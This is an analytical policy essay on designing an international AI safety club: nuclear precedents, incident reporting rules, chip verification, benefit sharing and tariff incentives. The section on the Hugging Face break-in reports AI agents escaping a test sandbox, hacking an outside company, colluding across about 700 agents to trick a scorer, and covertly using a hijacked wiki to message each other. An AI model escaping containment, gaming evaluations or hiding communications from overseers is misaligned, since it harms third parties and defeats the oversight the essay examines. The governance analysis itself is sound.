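For years, Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise. The American and Saudi governments announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement. Saudi negotiators could point to India as proof that Washington relaxes its terms for a valued partner. But they had a closer example in Iran, their main rival, which the 2015 agreement had allowed to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia could also buy reactors from China or Russia, so it would have had bargaining power without the Indian precedent.

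### What did not happen

No state left the NPT citing the exception for India. As Tellis wrote in his 2023 review of the deal, the non-proliferation regime survived.

The NPT's survival is a low standard for judging the exception. Leaving the treaty would alarm a government's neighbours and cut it off from most nuclear trade, so it may stay even if it has lost faith in the treaty. The exception might instead have weakened non-proliferation by leading exporters to interpret the rules loosely, or governments to stop objecting. China's sales to Pakistan seem to be an example of this damage, but the spread of the Additional Protocol is evidence against it.

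The deal has also not led to one of its promised benefits, a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which India had agreed to work towards. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted a plan to begin negotiations, but Pakistan prevented them from starting and kept blocking them for years. The five recognised nuclear powers have stopped producing plutonium for weapons, according to Kristensen and Korda, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea continue.

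Pakistan's diplomats named India's nuclear deals among their reasons for obstructing a ban on new production of fissile material for weapons. They argued that India could now import fuel and save its own uranium for weapons, so a ban would lock in an Indian advantage. This obstruction is probably the clearest harm linked to the exception, because the government responsible cited the deals as a reason. The fear that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons mattered even though India's plutonium stock had grown slowly.

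There were also other reasons. Pakistan had wanted a treaty to cover existing stocks since the 1990s, and the Geneva conference had been deadlocked for more than a decade before 2009. Pakistan might well have blocked the talks anyway. India could support the treaty without giving anything up as long as Pakistan kept blocking it.

Nobody can know what would have happened if the NSG had refused the United States in 2008. India might have kept building bombs and had less electricity, or offered better terms a few years later. France and Russia might have sold it fuel anyway, as China sold reactors to Pakistan. The evidence rules out a collapse of the regime and makes a huge surge in Indian plutonium unlikely, but it cannot show that the exception did no harm.

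### Which criticisms apply to an AI club

Substitution could be a bigger problem for AI than it was for uranium. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and uses 70,000 of them for banks, hospitals and offices and the other 30,000 in a laboratory closed to inspectors. If a club sells it 70,000 more for those civilian uses and inspects every one, the country can move its own 70,000 to the laboratory. That would more than triple the laboratory's computing power while every imported chip was still used as promised.

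India's weapons reactors needed so little uranium that they would probably have had enough without imports. But training frontier AI can take a large share of a country's best chips, so it matters more if imported chips free domestic ones for the laboratory. A chip can also be switched from office work to training a model in hours, while plutonium for a bomb requires months in a reactor and then a reprocessing plant. A club that inspects only what it sells would therefore learn little about the outsider's most dangerous work.

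The Chinese sales to Pakistan also suggest that if one member obtains an exception for its partner, another may supply its own partner without seeking one. Founders of an AI agreement could require each member to list its existing contracts, with quantities and end dates, when it joins, so that nobody can later extend an old contract to cover new chips or data centres.

Resentment among existing members had little visible effect in the nuclear case, but it may matter more in an AI club. The NPT was 40 years old in 2008, and its members would have lost a lot by leaving. Members of a new club would have weaker habits of compliance and fewer benefits to lose, so one that felt cheated could simply stop testing its models.

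Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the whole comparison is a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they give three reasons:

- **AI has far more uses.** Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of weapons, while AI is useful across the economy and is not itself a weapon.
- **AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.** Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers can move them, rivals can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Anyone can copy a published model.
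- **The military value of AI increases gradually.** Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. A slightly better AI model usually gives a slight advantage.

Some writers describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can supply. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

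Their third point creates a practical problem for any exception. India's 1974 explosion showed that it could build a bomb, and negotiators could then decide what trade to allow with a nuclear-armed state. But an outsider's AI capability would keep changing after the club made its decision, so terms that were safe one year might help the outsider build something dangerous the next. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could create a sharp threshold, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

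They also wrote before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That model is still general-purpose, but its ability to find software flaws gives governments more reason to treat access to such models as a security matter.

Their objection is strongest against a club that hopes to stop the spread of AI by withholding chips. It is weaker against what the Indian case suggests about favouritism, because the reactions of Pakistan and New Zealand had little to do with the physics of uranium. An aviation-style standards body would face similar complaints if it excused one powerful country from its safety rules.

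## What an outsider could promise, and what could be checked

A club that wants safety commitments from an outsider has to decide what to ask for and how it would detect a broken promise. Its requests could range from voluntary pledges to inspections, as India's promises to the nuclear suppliers did. The table starts with the commitments that would require an outsider to give up the least secrecy and freedom.

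| Commitment | What a breach would look like | How members might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | A company or government knows that an AI system has broken into outside computers, and keeps quiet | Victims, outside researchers, whistleblowers |
| Published safety frameworks | A developer publishes nothing, or ignores what it published | Anyone can see whether the document exists; compliance needs records and interviews |
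| Testing before release | A company releases an untested model, or gives testers a different version | Comparing release dates with test reports, and the tested model with the released one |
| Security for model weights | A developer leaves the weights poorly protected, or hides a theft | Security audits and trial attacks |
| Export controls on chips and models | Restricted chips reach a barred country, or a cloud company rents them to a barred customer | Chip registries, location checks, customer records |
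| Declared data centres | A large site is missing from the list, or holds more chips than declared | Satellite images, power data, site visits |
| Limits on training runs | A developer trains a model above the limit | Accounting for chip use at declared sites, and searching for undeclared ones |

An outsider could meet the lighter requests by copying existing law. California makes large developers explain how they govern safety, how they use independent assessments, how they protect the weights of unreleased models and how they respond to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Club members could read a company's explanation quickly, but they would need its internal records to learn whether it follows its own rules.

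Testing takes staff as well as legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models. The technology news site The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people when those powers took effect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for training limits, whose outright bans start between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The lower the threshold, the smaller the secret sites inspectors would have to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves during training, about 290 chips could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> run in 100 days. A 10<sup>27</sup> run would need about 290,000 chips to finish in the same time.

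### Would a duty to notify have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Incident notices are the least demanding commitment on the list, but even they are hard to word. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

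About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

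The order of events matters for any reporting deadline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates, and METR dates the start of the attack itself:

- **8 July:** Agents in the test begin exchanging messages.
- **11 July:** They start attacking Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
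- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.

California law already required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But KQED reports that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, not the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore did not have to tell the state anything. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack.

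The position in Europe is less clear. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the legal duty applies only to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the hijacking was an internal one it had never released.

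OpenAI told the Commission anyway. EU officials quoted by Euronext said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, had told them before the public knew.

The German wiki is a harder case. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over the dormant site and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm. Outside researchers found the site, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September. The Commission has since received OpenAI's report but will not say when.

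OpenAI asked California in August to widen its AI law to cover models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The table shows how that wording, the two existing laws and a simpler rule that a club could adopt would each apply to both incidents.

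| Rule | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | No, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a safety test | No, because nobody was hurt |
| EU AI Act | Unclear, because the main model was unreleased and the harm may be too small | Unclear, although OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI's proposed wording | Yes | Probably not, as no confidential information is known to have leaked |
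| Report any unauthorised access to outside computers | Yes | Arguable, if the site let anyone post |

The Hugging Face case is clearest under the simplest rule, because that rule depends on what the system did. An official can confirm that an AI system entered someone else's computers without first estimating the damage or asking whether the model was on sale. A club that also wanted reports of cases like the wiki could extend the rule to any escape from a test environment, whatever the system did afterwards.

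The agreement should define the start of the reporting period just as carefully. If developers had three days from discovery, OpenAI would have had until 23 July and would have met the deadline. If the three days ran from the start of the attack, the deadline would have been 14 July, almost a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives more time to a company with poor monitoring. A club could reduce that advantage by requiring developers to monitor their tests and letting victims report too. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI identified the source, and asking every developer to check its logs might have shortened the gap.

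Members would also struggle to know whether they had received every notice. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are allegations, and the counts depend on what qualifies as an incident. Still, if a state finds it this hard to get records from a company based there, a foreign government would probably find it harder.

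A notice is also of limited use if nobody can investigate afterwards. METR had three investigators at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, with about 1,300 full records of what agents did and thought. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR has since asked for more access in such cases, including being able to run the models involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An outsider's government would want at least as much control over foreign investigators as OpenAI had, so a club should agree on investigators' minimum access before an incident happens.

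### Finding the chips

The heavier commitments concern hardware. Checking them involves two tasks, and success at one is of little use without the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirming what declared chips are doing from making sure that no large group of chips is left undeclared.

Members could begin by counting the outsider's chips. The outsider would list its data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors would visit, check the chips against the list and install cameras, then return to confirm that none have been removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could start this immediately if they had physical access.

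Some checks need fewer visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which a remote auditor directs the camera, and short-notice requests for a buyer to send back particular chips. It rates video tours as relatively established and return requests as new, and both as relatively invasive. A chip could also help prove its location by answering coded messages from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server that sent the message. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such a network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

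Members can search for undeclared sites by looking for buildings and electricity use. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below that size, because smaller data centres look like ordinary commercial buildings. They base this threshold on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that members could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

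Ten thousand chips could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. Satellites would therefore help somewhat in enforcing a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but very little with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

Electricity records add some evidence because data centres use power steadily day and night. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and Ansari found no published figures for the method's false alarm rate. Inspectors could follow up with random visits. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden network in the United States. A group of 2,048 chips uses 3.3 megawatts, and the study estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could add that load without it standing out. Many more sites could hide smaller groups.

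Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, as Belfield's registry would, than search for secret buildings. Chips that left the factory before any registry existed are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has matched only 15% to a particular site. Epoch used public sources and looked for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should find many more. China also makes some of its own chips, and members would need access to its factories to count those.

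### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. They could learn more through "compute accounting", which compares the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, the remaining 300,000 could have performed about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is too few for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but three such months would be enough. A country with a million chips and the same 4% gap could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> run in about two years. The accounting therefore has to cover all sites together, and the gap has to stay small.

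Inspectors cannot confirm the declared work by asking for the company's code and data, since a rival government would then have the company's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way round this that combines monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides trust:

1. A simple device on the network cables records a short code for the data that passes through. The code matches only that exact data but does not reveal it.
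2. The outsider later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and both guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier codes, so the outsider cannot swap in a different model.
4. They repeat a sample of the work or test the model, and release only the result.

The result might be that a run stayed below the limit, or that the model a company released is the one evaluators tested.

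Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features inside AI chips because a device with one narrow job is easier for both sides to examine, and older factories can make it. They think a focused effort could produce such devices in as little as several months. That looks optimistic, because when *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a device for the cable between a data centre and the outside world in June 2026, it was still a schematic design. Building meters into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough new chips were in use.

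Software can also guess what chips are doing from their power and network use. In cooperative settings it has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to mislead it.

People can also provide evidence. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, and a club can protect and reward staff who report violations. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The protection has to be broad. California's law covers only employees in critical safety roles and leaves out freelancers and most junior staff, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. An engineer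 in a state that treats AI work as secret would risk much more than losing a job, and a club could offer little beyond asylum.

| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | Ready now | High, as foreigners enter the site | Does not show what the chips do |
| Satellite images | Ready now | Low, and needs no permission | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
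| Power data | Ready for rough checks | Moderate, as utilities must share records | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Monitoring devices | Designs and early research | High during installation, lower afterwards | Untested against a determined government |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Not built | Low if it works, because secrets stay encrypted | Both sides must trust the building and equipment |
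| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready now | High for the staff involved | Depends on people who may be afraid or loyal |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms the following April and found that those most useful for a treaty were still the least mature. A club founded in 2027 could therefore ask an outsider for incident notices, published frameworks, tests before release and a list of large data centres, and check most of these reasonably well. It could also include a training limit, but for several years it would have to station inspectors in the data centres or accept considerable doubt about compliance. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so the amount of doubt depends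 partly on how much access the outsider allows.

### A separation plan for chips

An outsider may well offer to open only some of its data centres to inspection, as India did with 14 of its 22 reactors. Suppose it has 1 million advanced chips, a realistic number given that Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million frontier chips to China, and opens the same proportion of them. As before, each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

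1. The outsider opens 1,000,000 × 14/22, or about 636,000 chips.
2. It keeps about 364,000 closed.
3. The closed chips together perform 364,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or about 1.46 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.
4. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take them 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (1.46 × 10<sup>20</sup>), or about 6.9 million seconds.
5. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run would take about 80 days.

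With no inspection, the full million chips would take 29 days to complete the largest run on the list. Opening almost two thirds of them to inspection would therefore delay that run by about seven weeks.

| Share open to inspection | Closed chips | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 58 days | 14 hours |
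| 14/22 (about 64%) | 364,000 | 80 days | 19 hours |
| 80% | 200,000 | 145 days | 35 hours |
| 90% | 100,000 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 95% | 50,000 | 579 days | 6 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | About 8 years | 29 days |

These times assume that every closed chip works on the same run without interruption. If half were busy with other work, the 80 days would become 160. Chips spread over distant sites would also lose some speed. But if better algorithms let developers build the same model with half the operations, the closed chips could train it in 40 days.

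Members can learn about the chips that an outsider opens to inspection, which is useful if those chips train and run the models that companies sell to the public. But partial inspection does not cap what the outsider can build, because it can also use its closed chips, and a large country can have plenty of those even if they are a small share of its total.

The share of chips under inspection can rise while nothing changes at the closed sites. Suppose the outsider imports another million chips and opens all of them to inspection. The share rises from 64% to 82%, but the 364,000 closed chips could still finish the run in 80 days. The closed stock could also grow if the imports took over civilian work and freed older chips for the closed sites, as critics feared foreign uranium would free India's own uranium for weapons.

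A club would do better to negotiate a maximum number of closed chips. For a 10<sup>27</sup> run to take at least a year, the outsider could keep no more than about 79,000 of its million chips closed, so it would have to open 92% of them. For a 10<sup>25</sup> run to take that long, it could keep fewer than 800 closed. The maximum would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved, and members would still need to look for chips that the outsider had not declared.

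### Military data centres

Most of the closed chips would probably belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Inspectors in their data centres might learn about weapons, targets or code-breaking, which few governments would allow. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited progress after five years of serious work. They are more hopeful about data centres, even those that handle military secrets, because the codes and the neutral data centre are meant to keep the data private.

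Location matters too, as it did when India kept everything inside its military hubs off limits to inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive sites now, so that inspecting them later does not require entering a military base. A club could make this a condition for new data centres with almost no burden on the outsider.

For data centres that must stay secret, they suggest research on building them into shipping containers. Inspectors would examine a container and its monitoring equipment, and the military could then move it to an undisclosed place. Members would know what the container could do without knowing where it was. Nobody has yet shown that the monitoring would survive the move and remain trustworthy.

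A maximum on closed chips might be easier to accept, because members could check it roughly without sending inspectors inside. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, the maximum of 79,000 chips would draw about 79 megawatts. The outsider could name its closed sites and let members measure the power entering each one. This would give only an estimate, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

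### What members would have to open

The outsider will ask for the same in return. A club that exempted its own members would invite the complaint India made about the NPT, that it was discriminatory.

Reciprocity is easy for the lighter commitments. Members can send incident notices, publish frameworks and test their models on the same terms as an outsider, and several already ask their companies to do some of this. Reciprocity becomes harder once inspectors count chips, because the members with the most advanced AI have the most to reveal. Scher and colleagues accept in their draft agreement that verification could leak sensitive information, but they still allow the United States and China to check each other independently. American companies would then have Chinese inspectors in their data centres. A neutral data centre would protect the companies' code and weights, but inspectors would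 still see the buildings, the equipment and the number of chips.

Requiring everyone to open the same percentage of their chips would also favor whoever has more. If a member with 5 million chips opened 14/22 of them, as the outsider with 1 million would, it would keep about 1.8 million closed and could finish a 10<sup>27</sup> run in 16 days, against 80 for the outsider. A government that sees the club as a way to preserve a lead would take this as proof. If each could instead keep at most 79,000 chips closed, both would need a year for the run, but the member would have to open more than 98% of its chips and the outsider 92%. Negotiators would probably settle somewhere between the two, and the member would resist the ceiling.

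A club without the United States could not promise access to the American sites that an outsider such as China would most want to see. The nine governments behind the Paris Declaration, for example, could open data centres to inspectors only on their own territory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could volunteer some access, as OpenAI did when it let METR in, though the US government might object to letting in foreign officials.

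Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and trying to break the equipment before governments rely on it. Each side could start by opening one civilian data centre, with a few thousand chips and no military customers, and letting the other's inspectors count the chips and try out the monitoring devices. A mistake at that scale would reveal little sensitive information, and engineers on both sides would learn which parts of the system fail.

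## What access could be exchanged, and whether withholding it works

A government that lets foreign inspectors count its chips will want something in return. Members of an AI safety club could offer it technology, information, trade or a say in the rules. Some of these would help the government avoid accidents, while others would mainly help it build more powerful AI. It probably wants the second kind more, but members will be less willing to provide it.

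### What members could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing. A country that leads in AI can share the resources for building it, the use of finished systems, or the money earned from it. The report is mainly about sharing with poorer countries, but it also suggests making access conditional on following safety rules. It compares such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad.

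The table extends their list to information, markets and votes, and rates each item for an outsider that already builds AI or soon could.

| Offer | Help with the outsider's safety | Help with its capability | What the outsider could offer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little | High | Inspected data centres and a maximum on closed chips |
| Use of models through a controlled interface | Moderate, as it can find flaws in its own software | Moderate, or high if it copies the answers to train a rival model | Verified users, and no copying or resale |
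| Model weights | Moderate | High and permanent | Strong security, and restraint in publishing its own weights |
| Safety research | High, if its developers use it | Usually low | Its own research |
| Evaluation results | Moderate | Low, if members keep their methods private | Results for its own models |
| Threat information | High | Low | Warnings from its own companies and networks |
| Markets | Little, unless products must pass safety tests | Indirect, through revenue | Access to its own market |
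| A vote on standards | Depends on the standards | Almost none | Acceptance of rules it helped to write |

Members cannot easily take chips back once they have shipped them. Dennis and colleagues point out that rented computing is more flexible, because the owner can adjust or withdraw it. They add that a cloud company could classify its customers' work to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. A club could therefore begin by renting computing power to the outsider from a member's data centre. The outsider's developers could then work without the chips being shipped abroad, but they would have to trust a foreign provider with their code.

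A controlled interface works in a similar way. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can check who is asking and refuse some requests. Handing over the weights ends that control, and Dennis and colleagues consider it practically impossible to recall a capability once it has spread this way. Some Chinese developers already publish their weights, so the outsider could offer to hold back any model that fails a safety test.

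Information about threats is the easiest thing to exchange. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit could endanger everyone's satellites. Warnings about stolen model weights or new ways around a model's safeguards would be similarly valuable. Evaluation results need a little more care. Members could tell the outsider that a model had helped amateurs plan a biological attack without explaining how the testers got it to do so.

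Offering money is less promising. A rich rival would not need it, and any recipient could spend it on chips. Governments also have a poor record of keeping promises to give money. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Sharing could also change how hard the outsider competes. If the outsider expects to benefit from AI even when it comes second, it has less reason to take risks to come first. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology brings a lagging country close enough to the leader that it decides to race. Warnings and safety research are less likely than chips to have this effect, so a cautious club would offer them first, though it should not expect much in return.

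### When would an outsider accept?

An outsider has reason to accept the club's terms when:

value of access − cost of restraint and inspection > value of what it can achieve alone

An example with invented numbers illustrates how lagging behind in AI affects an outsider's decision whether to join. Suppose having the world's best AI is worth $100 billion a year to the outsider, and each month it lags behind reduces that value by $4 billion. The club offers full access on terms that would cost the outsider $30 billion a year, so joining is worth $70 billion a year.

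| Lag without the club | Value of going alone | Value of joining | Decision | Most the terms could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $52 billion | $70 billion | Join | $48 billion |
| 8 months | $68 billion | $70 billion | Join, narrowly | $32 billion |
| 5 months | $80 billion | $70 billion | Stay out | $20 billion |
| 3 months | $88 billion | $70 billion | Stay out | $12 billion |

The outsider gains from joining on these terms only if it is more than seven and a half months behind. With a shorter lag, it can still gain from joining, but only if the club asks for less. A club that could demand inspections from a country a year behind might get only incident notices and published safety frameworks from one three months behind.

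The result depends heavily on the value assigned to each month of lag. At $15 billion a month, even a three-month lag costs the outsider $45 billion, and it would accept the original terms. Someone who thinks a small lead could decide a war would choose a figure at least that high. But members who believe this will also be reluctant to give up their lead, so the club is least willing to offer access when the outsider values it most.

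The comparison also leaves out what the outsider gains if members restrain their own companies. If Chinese officials feared an accident in an American laboratory, they might accept terms that looked like a bad deal in the table. The club can offer this restraint however small the lag becomes.

### What a tariff did in Nordhaus's model

A club can also penalize countries that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in *Climate Clubs* (2015) how large a penalty would persuade countries to cut their carbon emissions.

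Climate agreements suffer from free-riding because a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. In Nordhaus's simplest model, a country with 10% of world output chooses a carbon price only 10% as high as the one that is best for the world. Agreements without penalties do little better, and the stable ones in that model have only two or three members.

Members of his proposed club would all set a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff:

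- With no tariff, nobody joined.
- With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a 3% tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation.
- With a price of $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them.
- With a price of $100, some regions stayed out even at 10%, the highest tariff he tested.

His example for the United States shows why a small tariff can have a large effect. It assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that all other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would avoid paying the tariff and would collect it from the countries still outside.

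China joined in 63% of the combinations that included a tariff, India in 53%, and the European Union in 83%. These percentages depend on which combinations Nordhaus chose to test, so they are not forecasts. They suggest that tariffs would work less well on China and India, the two countries an AI club would most like to bring in, than on the European Union, at least when the rule is about carbon.

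At medium tariffs, a club that required a $100 carbon price produced a lower average price worldwide than one that required $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. An AI club that demanded a halt to frontier training could similarly end up with less restraint than one that demanded testing.

A general tariff has one large advantage over withholding AI technology, because a tariff still hurts an outsider that catches up in AI. In the earlier example, the outsider with a three-month lag was $18 billion a year better off alone, so any trade penalty that cost it more than that would make it join.

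But tariffs also cost the countries that impose them unusually little, at least in Nordhaus's model. He estimated that a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would raise American national income by 0.1%, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. He also assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate. That is hard to believe of China, which responded to American trade measures in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

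### Why real climate clubs have no teeth

The G7 established a Climate Club in December 2022. Its members discuss how to make steel, cement and other industrial goods with lower emissions, but they have not agreed on a common carbon price or a tariff on non-members.

The European Union has gone further on its own by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. This still differs from Nordhaus's plan because, as *What Is a Climate Club?* explains, a club uses trade penalties to make countries participate, while a border charge only taxes the carbon. A foreign steelmaker can reduce the European charge by cutting emissions at one factory, whatever its government does about the rest of the economy.

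A tariff on every product from countries outside an agreement would probably break World Trade Organization members' promises to limit their tariffs and to treat each other equally. It would also be politically difficult, since a government that imposed it would have to explain higher prices to voters and would risk losing exports if other countries retaliated. A voluntary agreement avoids these problems but cannot stop members from leaving. The United States faced no penalty when it gave notice in 2019 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change, as Pomerleau (2020) noted in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*.

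Nobody has tested Nordhaus's percentages on real governments. An AI club would face the same legal and political obstacles if it used general tariffs. It could more easily restrict chips, because governments already control exports for national security, but how much this would pressure an outsider depends on how well it can manage without those chips.

### Three months behind

For China, analysts have measured something close to the lag in the example. Raschka got his figure of about three months by taking the score of the best model with downloadable weights and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was now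 at 368.

Moonshot had been only 64 days behind when it published the weights on 4 November. By this measure the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Raschka also puts the lag at release at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, two earlier Chinese models. There is no sign in these figures that American chip controls have lengthened the lag.

Other measurements put the open models further behind. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may be closer to real ability. A nine-month lag would be long enough for the club in the invented example to get its full terms.

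All of these analyses compare only released models. American and Chinese companies may have had better ones in private for some time. The gap in ability can also widen while the lag stays at three months, if progress speeds up.

A larger problem for the comparison is that Moonshot may not have reached this position alone. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had access to such chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive also disputed the White House's account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

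If Kratsios was right, the three-month lag shows what a Chinese developer can do under leaky restrictions. A club would need to know how far behind the same developer would be if the leaks stopped, and the three-month figure is little help in estimating that.

### An alternative anyone can download

Moonshot's published weights also affect the club's bargaining with other outsiders. A country with no frontier developer can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind without training anything. A government that distrusts Chinese software can use Amazon's Ergo, an American model whose weights came out on 1 December. Raschka puts it about six months behind.

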